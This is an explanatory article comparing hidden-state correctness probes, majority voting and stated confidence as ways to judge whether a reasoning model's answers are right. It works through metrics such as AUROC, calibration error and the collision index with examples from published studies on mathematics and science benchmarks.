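# Correctness probes on reasoning traces compared with majority voting and stated confidence

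## What are the three signals, and how is a confidence signal scored?

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. These models do well on mathematics and science problems but still make mistakes, and the argument for a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as the argument for a right one. Correctness probes, majority voting and stated confidence are three ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be right without using an answer key.

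A *trace* is one complete attempt at a problem, consisting of the chain of thought and the final answer. The model writes it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token passes through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of activations for that token, called a *hidden state*, which is often several thousand numbers long. Sampling involves some randomness, so a second run on the same problem gives a different trace, perhaps with a different answer.

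### The three signals

A *correctness probe* is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and returns a probability that an answer is right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, 2025) split each trace into segments containing an answer, had another model check those answers against the reference solution, and trained a small network on the last-layer hidden state at the end of each segment. Using a probe requires access to hidden states, which companies that sell a model only through an interface do not normally provide. Training one also requires labelled answers, but Zhang and colleagues used at most 1,000 examples per training set. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model has already computed the hidden states while writing the trace.

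*Majority voting* does not use the model's internals. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling several traces and returning the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. Many papers call this method self-consistency. The *vote share*, the fraction of traces that give the winning answer, also serves as a confidence score. If five of eight traces return 204, two return 210 and one returns 96, the vote returns 204 with a share of 5/8, or 0.625. If the answer being judged is instead one particular trace's 210, the score is the share of traces that agree with it, which is 2/8, or 0.25. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports both versions.

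Voting needs no training or activations, but a program must be able to match equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. Wang and colleagues restrict the method to problems whose answers come from a fixed set, and note that free text would require another way to measure whether two outputs agree. Generating the traces is the larger burden. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), the open-weight model Qwen3-8B generated about 16,000 tokens per attempt at a problem from the AIME mathematics contest, so a vote over eight traces takes roughly 128,000 tokens.

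*Stated confidence*, also called verbalized confidence, is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) asked for it in the same prompt as the problem. The response had to end with a line for the answer and a line for a confidence from 1 to 100, which they divided by 100. They also tried a separate pass in which the model reads the problem, the finished trace and the answer, and then rates the answer. Asking in the same prompt adds a few tokens. A separate pass can use as many tokens as another trace, because the model may reason at length before rating the answer; Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens. Both methods work with a single trace. When they had several, they averaged the confidence over the traces that gave the majority answer.

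A variant called *P(True)* measures confidence without asking the model for a number. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model the question and its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probability it assigned to "True". This requires one short extra request and an interface that exposes token probabilities. Their models had at most 52 billion parameters and predate reasoning models, so P(True) was developed with much shorter chains of thought.

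### Judging one answer and choosing among several

There are two different uses for a confidence score, and a method can be good at one and bad at the other.

In *judging*, the user has a single answer and must decide whether to accept it, withhold it, send it to a human or spend more computation on the problem. Scores must be comparable across problems because a threshold such as 0.8 has to mean roughly the same thing for every problem.

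*Choosing* means returning one answer from several traces on the same problem. Only the order of the scores within that problem matters. Majority voting is one way of choosing. Two other methods use a score for every trace. *Best-of-N selection* returns the answer of the highest-scoring trace among N, and the *weighted vote* counts each trace in proportion to its score. Success is measured by plain accuracy. Its upper limit is *oracle accuracy*, the share of problems on which at least one sampled trace is right, because no selection rule can return an answer that wasn't sampled.

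Suppose a score gives 0.9 to every answer to an easy problem and 0.2 to every answer to a hard one. It separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well across problems, but it is useless for choosing among traces on the same problem because they all tie. Now suppose another score gives the right and wrong answers 0.9 and 0.8 on one problem, and 0.3 and 0.2 on another. Choosing the answer with the higher score gives the right answer both times. But the score is a poor guide to whether a single answer is right, because with a threshold of 0.5 the user accepts a wrong answer at 0.8 and rejects a right one at 0.3. Partly for this reason, Althoubi argues that researchers should test confidence signals on the decisions they lead to as well as on how well they separate right answers from wrong ones.

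### Scoring a judge

The most common measure in this literature is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its practical meaning is simpler than its name. Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher score, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(score of right > score of wrong) + ½ · P(the two scores are equal)

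A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Take six answers to six different problems:

| Answer | Right? | Score | Half the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | yes | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| B | yes | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| C | no | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| D | yes | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| E | no | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| F | no | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Three right answers and three wrong ones make nine right-wrong pairs. A and B each score higher than all three wrong answers. D scores higher than E and F but lower than C. The right answer scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.89.

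Halving every score changes none of these comparisons, so AUROC stays at 0.89. But the halved scores are much worse as probabilities, because their *calibration* is worse. Answer A, for example, is right, but its halved score implies that it is more likely wrong. A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.7 are right about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, we sort the answers by score and divide them into bins. ECE is the average gap between a bin's average score and its fraction of right answers, weighted by bin size. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equally many predictions in each.

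Two bins of three are enough for six answers. The top bin (A, B, C) has an average score of 0.80 and two of three answers right, a gap of 0.13. The bottom bin (D, E, F) has an average score of 0.40 and one of three right, a gap of 0.07. The ECE is 0.10. Halving the scores lowers the averages to 0.40 and 0.20 but leaves the fractions of right answers the same, so the gaps grow to 0.27 and 0.13 and the ECE doubles to 0.20.

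ECE can also miss a failure. If all six answers get a score of 0.5, the ECE is zero because half of them are right, but the score no longer separates right answers from wrong ones, so AUROC is 0.5. The *Brier score* is sensitive to both kinds of failure. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The original six scores give 0.15, the halved scores 0.22 and the constant score 0.25.

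Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than low AUROC. A few hundred labelled answers are enough to fit a curve that rescales the scores, but no rescaling that preserves their order will improve AUROC. Kadavath and colleagues found that a chat-tuned model's answer probabilities on multiple-choice questions looked badly miscalibrated, and that a temperature adjustment (a single constant that flattens the probabilities) largely fixed this on three evaluations. They also found that adding worked examples to the P(True) prompt mainly improved calibration and had less effect on AUROC.

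Del and colleagues report only AUROC because, they say, models often state confidence on a skewed scale and vote share is coarse. With two traces, for example, the winning share can only be 0.5 or 1. Coarse shares also produce many ties, and each counts as half a win, which limits the AUROC of a vote over few traces.

A user who plans to withhold doubtful answers may care more about the *risk-coverage curve*. It ranks answers by score and shows the error rate among the top answers kept (risk) for each fraction kept (coverage). In the example, keeping A and B gives no errors at a coverage of one third. Keeping three answers gives a risk of 1/3, keeping four gives 1/4, keeping five gives 2/5, and keeping all six gives 1/2. The average of the six risks, 0.25, is the area under the curve, or AURC. Lower is better, and halving the scores again changes nothing. Yu and colleagues tested several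 models on five mathematics benchmarks and ranked the answers by eight-trace vote share. On average, 7.2% of the top tenth of answers were wrong, as were 19.2% of the top half.

AURC depends heavily on how many of the answers are wrong. For that same vote share, Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.849 and an AURC of 0.020 on easy school problems, compared with 0.925 and 0.363 on AIME. The vote share ranked answers better on AIME, but its AURC was far higher because the models made many more mistakes there. AURCs are comparable only when they are computed on the same answers, or at least on answers of similar accuracy.

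Researchers normally compute AUROC over answers to many problems together, which gives a *pooled* AUROC. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), about 99% of the resulting pairs compare answers to different problems. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) separates out the *within-problem* AUROC, which compares right and wrong answers to the same problem. A score that tracks only the difficulty of the problem can do well on pairs from different problems, but its within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

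### The benchmarks

Five test sets come up again and again.

- **GSM8K** contains grade-school word problems in arithmetic, 1,319 of them in the test set that Del and colleagues used.
- **MATH-500** contains 500 competition problems, which the team behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) drew at random from the test set of the larger MATH collection after moving the other 4,500 test problems into its training data.
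- **AIME**, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year, and papers often combine two or three years.
- **HMMT**, the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, is also for high-school students, and the February 2026 set in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has 33 problems.
- **GPQA-Diamond** contains 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry; as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the selection, both expert checkers answered each question correctly and most skilled non-experts got it wrong.

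Benchmark size matters because AUROC needs wrong answers as well as right ones. Qwen3-8B was right on 94.8% of MATH-500 at the first attempt in Althoubi's runs, so the whole comparison depends on 26 wrong answers. Estimates on AIME can be very imprecise. Del and colleagues measured the stated confidence of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on 60 AIME problems with one trace each and got an AUROC of 0.58 with a bootstrap standard deviation of 0.21. On GSM8K the same model had an AUROC of 0.70, give or take 0.02. A difference of a few hundredths between two methods on AIME alone is weak evidence that one is better.

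### Why a four-option test caps AUROC

The answer format also affects how well a confidence signal can score, because it determines how often a blind guess is right. A blind guess almost never succeeds on AIME, where the answer is an integer between 0 and 999 (a range stated in the *MathArena* (2025) prompt), but it succeeds a quarter of the time on GPQA-Diamond. A lucky guess counts as a right answer, but nothing in the model's output or activations can distinguish it from a guess that failed. Even an ideal confidence signal will therefore misrank some pairs.

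Althoubi turns this into a formula. Let *a* be the model's accuracy and *c* the chance rate, 0.25 with four options. Assume that the model knows the answer to a fraction K of the questions and guesses uniformly on the rest. Accuracy is then a = K + (1 − K)c, and solving for K gives

K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Of the right answers, a share K/a comes from knowledge and a share (1 − K)c/a from luck. All the wrong answers are failed guesses. A perfect signal places every known answer above every failed guess and wins all of those pairs. Between a lucky guess and a failed one it can only toss a coin, so it wins half. The highest possible AUROC is

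ceiling = K/a + ½ · (1 − K)c/a

Althoubi's worked example is Gemma-3-12B, an open-weight Google model without reasoning training. On GPQA-Diamond, its eight-trace vote share had an AUROC of 0.605, not far above the guessing level of 0.5. The model's accuracy was only 0.386, so K is 0.181, and by this account 53% of its right answers were lucky. This limits the AUROC to 0.470 + 0.265 = 0.735. The vote share covered about 45% of the distance from 0.5 to that ceiling, compared with 21% if the maximum is taken to be 1.

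The cap rises with accuracy. It is 0.927 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, at an accuracy of 0.695. With a thousand possible answers, there is almost no cap, and a model with Gemma's accuracy on AIME would have a ceiling of 0.999. An AUROC of 0.75 is therefore not equally good on GPQA-Diamond and AIME, and a drop from mathematics to science questions may be partly due to the answer format.

The exact figure is only as reliable as the assumption about guessing. Althoubi points out that partial knowledge would lower the true ceiling, which is correct for a model that can rule out an option or two. But if a model is drawn to a particular wrong option, it does worse than chance when it guesses, so fewer of its right answers come from luck and the ceiling rises. If Gemma-3-12B were right on only 10% of its guesses, its ceiling would be about 0.91 by the same reasoning. All sixteen combinations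 of model and multiple-choice benchmark that Althoubi checked stayed below the formula's bound, the closest by 0.094, but they would also have stayed below a looser bound.

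## How does a probe read correctness from a reasoning trace?

Correctness probes grew out of research on detecting from a model's activations whether a statement is true. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell showed that a model's hidden states predict quite well whether a statement it has just processed is correct. Burns and colleagues found that a linear probe could separate true statements from false ones even without labelled examples. A reasoning trace is harder to label than a single statement because it may contain several answers, some of which the model later abandons. Zhang and colleagues therefore labelled every answer in the trace.

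### Turning a trace into training data

They used five open-weight models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on traces from its reasoning model R1 (their names begin with "R1-Distill"). A sixth, QwQ-32B, learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The procedure for each trace has four steps:

1. A program splits the chain of thought into paragraphs at blank lines. It starts a new *chunk* at any paragraph with a phrase such as "wait", "double-check", "alternatively" or "another way", since these tend to mark a check or a change of approach.
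2. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, receives the chunks and the reference answer. It extracts the answer each chunk reaches, if there is one, and marks it right or wrong.
3. The program merges any chunk without an answer into the nearest chunk that has one.
4. The reasoning model's last-layer hidden state at the last token of the chunk becomes the probe's input, and Gemini's verdict becomes the label.

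Suppose a trace reaches 210, rechecks the work after a "wait" and settles on 204, which is correct. This trace yields two training examples, one wrong and one right. Because one trace can yield several examples, 1,000 MATH problems produced 6,259 labelled chunks for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, about 77% of them right.

### The network and its loss

The probe is a two-layer network. For a hidden state e, it computes

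p = σ(ReLU(eW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂)

where the W's and b's are learned weights, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimises a weighted cross-entropy over the N chunks:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ w·α·y·log p + (1 − y)·log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and w is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. Without w, the many right answers from a strong model would dominate the loss. The experimenter sets α to strengthen or weaken this correction. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, w was about 0.30 and α was 2, so each right answer counted 0.6 times as much as each wrong one.

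Because the loss is weighted, the probe's ideal output for an answer with a 77% chance of being right is 0.67 instead of 0.77. The training objective therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, and one has to measure it.

Zhang and colleagues tried hidden layers of 32, 16 and 0 units. With 0 units the network is a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations passed through σ. For each of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, they ranked all 216 settings by validation accuracy and kept the smallest network among the top ten. That network was linear for 15 of the combinations, so a linear probe was usually close to the best setting, though not necessarily the most accurate.

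### How well the probe ranks answers

On new problems from the same source, the R1-Distill-Llama-8B probe had an AUROC of 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH and 0.80 on AIME 2025. Zhang and colleagues write that every probe scored above 0.7, but their table lists 0.67 for this model on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic questions. The highest mathematics score they single out, above 0.9, came from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on AIME. I would not rely on that score to choose a method, because it comes from 104 answers to 25 problems.

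The other five AIME problems were excluded because the model's traces ran past 30,000 tokens, but a user with a hard problem can't discard such traces.

All these AUROCs are computed over pooled intermediate answers rather than traces, so a trace that restates the same answer eight times contributes eight data points.

The calibration errors are mostly small:

| ECE of the probe | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
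| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the expected calibration errors (ECE) as below 0.1, but six of the 24 values are 0.10 or higher, four of them on AIME. A probe with a low ECE can also be poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. On GSM8K, the QwQ-32B probe had an ECE of only 0.03, but at a threshold of 0.5 it accepted 99% of the right answers and nearly all of the wrong ones.

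Accuracy can also make a probe look better than it is. The R1-Distill-Llama-8B probe classified 85% of the AIME answers correctly, but only 37% of the answers it accepted were right, and it accepted only 38% of the right answers. These figures imply that about 12% of the answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have been about 88% accurate.

The paper shows that hidden states contain usable information about correctness, but not that a probe is the best way to get it, because it doesn't compare the probe with majority voting, stated confidence or a baseline that uses only the text of the trace. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) includes a text baseline for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems. This classifier uses eleven features, including how often the model verifies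 or backtracks, where the final answer appears and how long the sentences are. It reached an AUROC of 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger, while a hidden-state probe reached 0.81 for both. The difference is statistically clear but smaller than the 0.05 minimum that the team had set in advance for crediting the hidden states. The text features alone therefore matched most of the probe's performance, although adding the probe's score to them improved the ranking, so the probe captures some information that they miss.

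### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the signal comes from training on long chains of thought. On MATH, they compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model built on the same base model. The chat model writes a short solution with one answer, so they took the hidden state at the end of its output. For a fairer match, they also tested the reasoning model's probe on final answers only. The chat model's probe did much worse on classification and calibration. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on long chains of thought strengthens a model's ability to verify its own answers.

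Other differences between the models could also explain the result. With one answer per problem, the chat model's probe had at most 1,000 training examples, while the reasoning model's had 6,259. The two models also make different mistakes, and some may be easier to detect. Later work makes a sharp divide between the two kinds of model look unlikely. Subhnil and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Yuan and colleagues decoded correctness from instruction-tuned models as well as from a distilled reasoning model.

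### Reading during the trace and after it

A probe can also read correctness from hidden states before the model produces an answer. Zhang and colleagues labeled every paragraph in a chunk by whether the answer at the chunk's end was correct, then trained a probe on the paragraphs' hidden states, again with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the chunk, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower at the 95% mark. Most of the increase came in the first and last tenths.

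They take the early figures as evidence of a significant signal before the answer exists. But an accuracy of 65% or 69% is weak evidence for that, because around 70% of this model's MATH test answers were right (as implied by the main probe's precision and recall), so calling every answer right would do about as well. The AUROC, which doesn't reward calling every answer right, also rose towards the end of the chunk. That is better evidence that a probe is most accurate once the answer is nearly complete.

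Other experiments differ on when the signal appears. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that linear probes detect it within the first few reasoning tokens, and that it stays about level after that in a sample balanced for difficulty. A signal that early can't come from checking an argument the model hasn't written yet, which is one reason to ask whether probes mainly detect hard problems. Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSearch*, found a steady rise instead. They trained a 3-million-parameter model from scratch on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target, and their probes' AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end of the trace. A finished trace in this puzzle shows fairly plainly whether the search reached the target, so the high final value may not carry over to ordinary mathematics.

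Where a probe reads in the trace also affects how simple it can be. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tried to predict which option a model would eventually choose from arbitrary points in the trace. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, while *attention probes*, which learn which tokens to weight and pool information across them, succeeded. Although these probes predicted the answer rather than its correctness, the result suggests why a linear probe is enough for Zhang and colleagues, who read only where the model has just finished stating an answer.

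Their choice of the last layer is harder to defend. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) found that probes for the final answer worked best between the middle and the last layer, and Subhnil and colleagues chose layers 23 and 24 after testing correctness probes on each layer. Nwadike and colleagues also criticise the choice because the model has finished almost all of its computation by the last layer.

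### What the label makes the probe measure

In the example above, the chunk ending in 210 counts as wrong because Zhang and colleagues label each chunk by its own answer. Subhnil and colleagues label every step by the final answer, so the same chunk counts as right because the trace later reaches the correct answer. They prove that the best possible probe under this scheme returns, at each step, the probability that the trace will end correctly, given the hidden states so far. The probe's output during the trace is therefore a forecast, which at the end is also a judgment of the answer.

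This kind of probe can score two wrong traces very differently. Subhnil and colleagues sampled fresh continuations from many points in each wrong trace to see whether the model could still have recovered. In a *near miss*, it could have recovered from every point they tested. In other traces, the model had a chance until one *fatal step*, after which almost no continuation succeeded. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the probe gave a score of at least 0.5 to 47% of the near misses and 81% of the traces with a fatal step. Traces on problems that the model could hardly ever solve did about as badly as those with a fatal step.

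The probe was well calibrated overall and had an AUROC of 0.81, but a user who accepted every answer it scored above 0.5 would have let through most of the wrong ones. This can happen with a well-calibrated probe because wrong traces were a minority.

How a probe ranks wrong traces depends on its training as well as on what the model encodes. The team trained a second probe on the same layers, using the success rates of the sampled continuations as labels for wrong traces. The first probe scored a trace with a fatal step above a near miss 76% of the time, while the second did so only 40% of the time. The probes also differed in architecture and training schedule, so the labels may not account for the whole reversal.

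### Stopping early

If a probe can predict whether an intermediate answer is correct, its scores can also determine when to stop reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH. The probe scores each intermediate answer in turn, and the system stops at the first one whose score exceeds a threshold and returns it.

Without early stopping, the model was right on 88.6% of the problems. A probe threshold of 0.85 cut token use by about 24% and lowered accuracy to 88.2%, a difference of about two problems in 500. A threshold of 0.9 cut token use by 19% with no loss of accuracy. Any rule for stopping early would save some tokens, so the useful comparison is with a system that always stops after a fixed number of intermediate answers. With a similar number of tokens, that system reached about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a threshold of 0.8.

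Nwadike and colleagues object that the test allowed 10,000 tokens per problem. When they ran R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, 56.7% of the traces exceeded that limit, so the savings might not extend to contest problems, though this doesn't undermine the MATH result. They also note that MATH was public before DeepSeek trained these models, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers.

Later systems vary the stopping rule. *LYNX* (2025) considers stopping only when the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively". *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports 98% of full accuracy with 26% fewer tokens. The same probe, trained on MATH-500, used 25% fewer tokens on AIME 2025 and 35% fewer on GPQA-Diamond, with small losses in accuracy. These results partly answer the first objection.

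Zhang and colleagues conclude from the wasted tokens that reasoning models encode correctness but fail to use it. Nwadike and colleagues tested a related idea by pushing their small model's activations along the directions that predicted correctness, but none of the directions consistently improved its answers. The model was a 3-million-parameter puzzle solver, so the result is weak evidence about large models, though it illustrates how a probe can extract information that the model may be unable to act on. A user who only wants to judge answers doesn't need the model to act on that information.

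### Scoring every step

The other main design scores the reasoning itself. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2026) trains a small transformer to estimate whether each step of a solution is correct. Its main competitors are *process reward models*, separate language models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters that read the written solution and score it step by step.

One version of ReProbe takes the hidden states from all layers at every token of a reasoning step, and the other takes the attention weights on the five preceding tokens and the scores of the most likely next tokens. A linear layer compresses these inputs, and a single transformer layer relates the tokens of the step to one another. The probe then averages the result over the step, and a two-layer classifier turns the average into the score. The probe has fewer than 10 million parameters; an earlier version of the paper, *Reasoning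 with Confidence* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025), gives the figure as 9.8 million.

For training data, Ni and colleagues sampled three solutions to each of 10,800 mathematics problems and had a language model mark every step. The marking model was either DeepSeek-R1 or the model that wrote the solutions. They call the second option self-supervised, but the marking model is given the reference answer in both cases, so the method still needs an answer key. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with human labels on 95% of the steps in a large mathematics set and on 87% in a small sample of proofs.

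The measure here is *PR-AUC*, the area under the precision-recall curve for detecting wrong steps. Random guessing scores roughly the share of steps that are wrong, rather than the 0.5 it scores on AUROC, so the first row of the table is the baseline for each column. Qwen3-8B generated the solutions with its thinking mode off.

| PR-AUC for wrong steps | MATH | GSM8K | ProofNet | ScienceQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
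| Random score | 0.173 | 0.061 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| P(True) | 0.164 | 0.059 | 0.172 | 0.263 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k | 0.586 | 0.613 | 0.301 | 0.404 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.531 | 0.702 | 0.310 | 0.429 |
| ReProbe, hidden states, self-labelled | 0.558 | 0.673 | 0.264 | 0.553 |

The two 7-billion-parameter reward models slightly outperform ReProbe on mathematics, including the undergraduate proofs of ProofNet. ReProbe does much better than they do on the school science questions, even though it was trained only on mathematics. P(True) is no better than a random score on MATH and GSM8K. The probe has an advantage because the same judging prompt produced its training labels and the test labels, while the reward models were trained on other definitions of a good step.

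Ni and colleagues also tested a linear probe trained to label individual tokens. On MATH, its PR-AUC was 0.112 lower than ReProbe's. A transformer trained on the same token labels scored 0.046 lower than ReProbe, so less than half of the linear probe's drop comes from the labels and the rest from its simpler network. This is consistent with the success of linear probes at the end of a chunk, because errors can occur anywhere in a step. The end of a step is still the most informative place, since the final token affected the score more than any other token in about 40% of steps.

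ReProbe scores a whole solution by its lowest-scoring step, because one bad step can ruin the answer. Using this score to choose among 10 solutions gave Qwen3-8B an accuracy of 96.1% to 97.8% on GSM8K, depending on the version, compared with 97.6% for majority voting. On ScienceQA, it gave 95.8% to 97.1%, compared with 92.5%. There is no majority voting result for MATH, and GSM8K doesn't separate the methods because it is too easy for this model.

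The results are less favourable for traces in native thinking mode, which matter most here. These traces have no numbered steps, so the team treated each sentence as a step and used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. For Qwen3-1.7B, ReProbe had a higher average PR-AUC on mathematics than the best reward model, 0.403 against 0.371. For Qwen3-32B, it was well behind, at 0.631 against 0.748. In best-of-10 selection with Qwen3-1.7B, ReProbe averaged 60.6% over five datasets, the same as picking the trace to which the model assigned the highest probability, and below the best reward model's 63.0%. Part of the reason may be that the team cut off the training traces at 1,024 tokens, so the probe learned from the opening of the model's reasoning but was then used to score all of it.

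## Why does agreement between traces suggest a right answer, and when does it mislead?

A probe reads the hidden states of one trace, while a majority vote uses only the final answers of several. The most common answer wins, even without more than half of the votes.

Wang and colleagues based the method on the hypothesis that correct chains of thought tend to agree on the final answer more than incorrect ones do, even when they take different routes to it. Correct traces agree almost by definition, because a mathematics problem normally has one right answer. The hypothesis could be false if incorrect traces agree just as often, but an arithmetic slip, a misread condition and a forgotten case should lead to three different wrong answers. If wrong answers do differ like this, the right answer can get the most votes even when most traces are wrong, and an answer that many traces share is probably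 right.

The first results were consistent with this explanation. On GSM8K, PaLM-540B, a Google model, scored 56.5% when it produced a single answer by taking the most likely token at every step, and 74.4% with voting over 40 traces per problem. But this gain is only indirect evidence about how the errors are spread.

### Eight traces at the same accuracy

Suppose that each of eight independent traces is right with probability 0.4. In one case the errors scatter evenly over six wrong values, so each value has a probability of 0.1. In the other, every wrong trace gives the same wrong value. Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, gives the formula for the accuracy of the vote when ties are split evenly, and the calculation goes as follows:

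| Right traces out of 8 | How often this happens | Vote is right, errors over six values | Vote is right, errors on one value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 or 1 | 10.6% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 20.9% | 26% | 0% |
| 3 | 27.9% | 88% | 0% |
| 4 | 23.2% | 99.8% | 50% |
| 5 or more | 17.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | | 71% | 29% |

Most of the difference comes from the row with three right traces. Three right votes usually beat five scattered errors but always lose to five identical ones. A single trace is right 40% of the time, so voting raises accuracy by 31 points when errors scatter and lowers it by 11 when they are identical. More traces widen the gap. With 40, the vote is right about 99% of the time if the errors scatter and about 10% of the time if they are identical. Liu proves that, in the limit of many traces, the result depends only on whether the right answer is the model's most likely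 answer.

In practice, a model's wrong answers can scatter enough to make a large difference to the vote. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed 256 attempts at each MATH-500 problem by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small chat model. The vote was right on 45% of the problems, but more than half the attempts were right on only 20%. On the rest of the problems the vote got right, the right answer won with half the votes or fewer. At least one attempt was right on 88% of the problems, so always picking a right attempt when there was one would have been far more accurate than voting. The vote stopped improving after about 64 attempts, because further attempts mostly make the model's most common answer win more reliably, whether it is right or wrong.

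The same reasoning shows what agreement is worth as a confidence signal. Let p be the chance that a trace is right and C the chance that two wrong traces give the same answer. Two independent traces agree on the right answer with probability p² and on a wrong one with probability (1 − p)²C. If they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²C)

If each trace has a 40% chance of being right (p = 0.4), two traces that agree are right 73% of the time when the errors scatter evenly over six values (C = 1/6), and 31% of the time when the errors all coincide (C = 1). In the second case, seeing two traces agree should make a user slightly less confident than seeing one trace alone.

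### Thinking makes wrong answers coincide more often

Althoubi estimated C from real traces and tested whether reasoning changes it by running Qwen3 with thinking turned on and off. A flag in Qwen3's prompt template switches thinking without changing the weights, which avoids the usual differences in training data, and often in size, between a reasoning model and a chat model. Althoubi ran the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on five benchmarks: MATH-500, 90 AIME problems, 83 problems from the AMC (the contests that lead to AIME), GPQA-Diamond and 300 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. Each model produced eight traces per problem. The prompt, sampling settings, 32,768-token limit and exact-match grader stayed the same.

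The measure is the *collision index*. For a problem with n wrong traces, of which nₐ give the wrong answer a, it is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

The index is the fraction of pairs of wrong traces that give the same answer. Suppose the right answer is 204, and five traces return 204, two return 210 and one returns 96. The three wrong traces form three pairs, one of which matches, so the index is 1/3. The index can be calculated only for problems with at least two wrong traces, and Althoubi averaged it over all of those problems.

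| Collision index | 8B, thinking on | 8B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 0.509 | 0.379 | 0.487 | 0.297 |
| AIME | 0.263 | 0.141 | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| AMC | 0.253 | 0.218 | 0.594 | 0.163 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.771 | 0.650 | 0.744 | 0.609 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.748 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.590 |

The index is higher with thinking on in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. The multiple-choice values are high partly because each question has few wrong options. GPQA-Diamond has three per question, so even errors spread evenly across them would give an index of 0.33.

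The index might differ between the two modes because they fail on different problems. With thinking on, the 8B model made two or more errors on 25 MATH-500 problems, compared with 117 with thinking off, and those 25 are presumably harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes made at least two errors. The index was still higher with thinking on in all nine comparisons with enough problems, although the MATH-500 difference at 8B shrank from 0.130 to 0.084.

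The evidence is stronger for multiple-choice questions than for mathematics. On the matched problems, the 95% intervals for all five mathematics comparisons include zero, while three of the four multiple-choice intervals exclude it. The mathematics samples have only 12 to 28 problems each. Althoubi reasonably relies on every difference having the same sign, but the comparisons are not independent, because both models come from one family and attempted the same problems.

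Althoubi also reports that thinking cut the number of distinct answers on the open-ended benchmarks to 43–65% of the number without it. I put less weight on this because a model that makes fewer errors will produce fewer distinct answers anyway. On AIME, 72% of the 8B model's traces were right with thinking on and 19% with it off.

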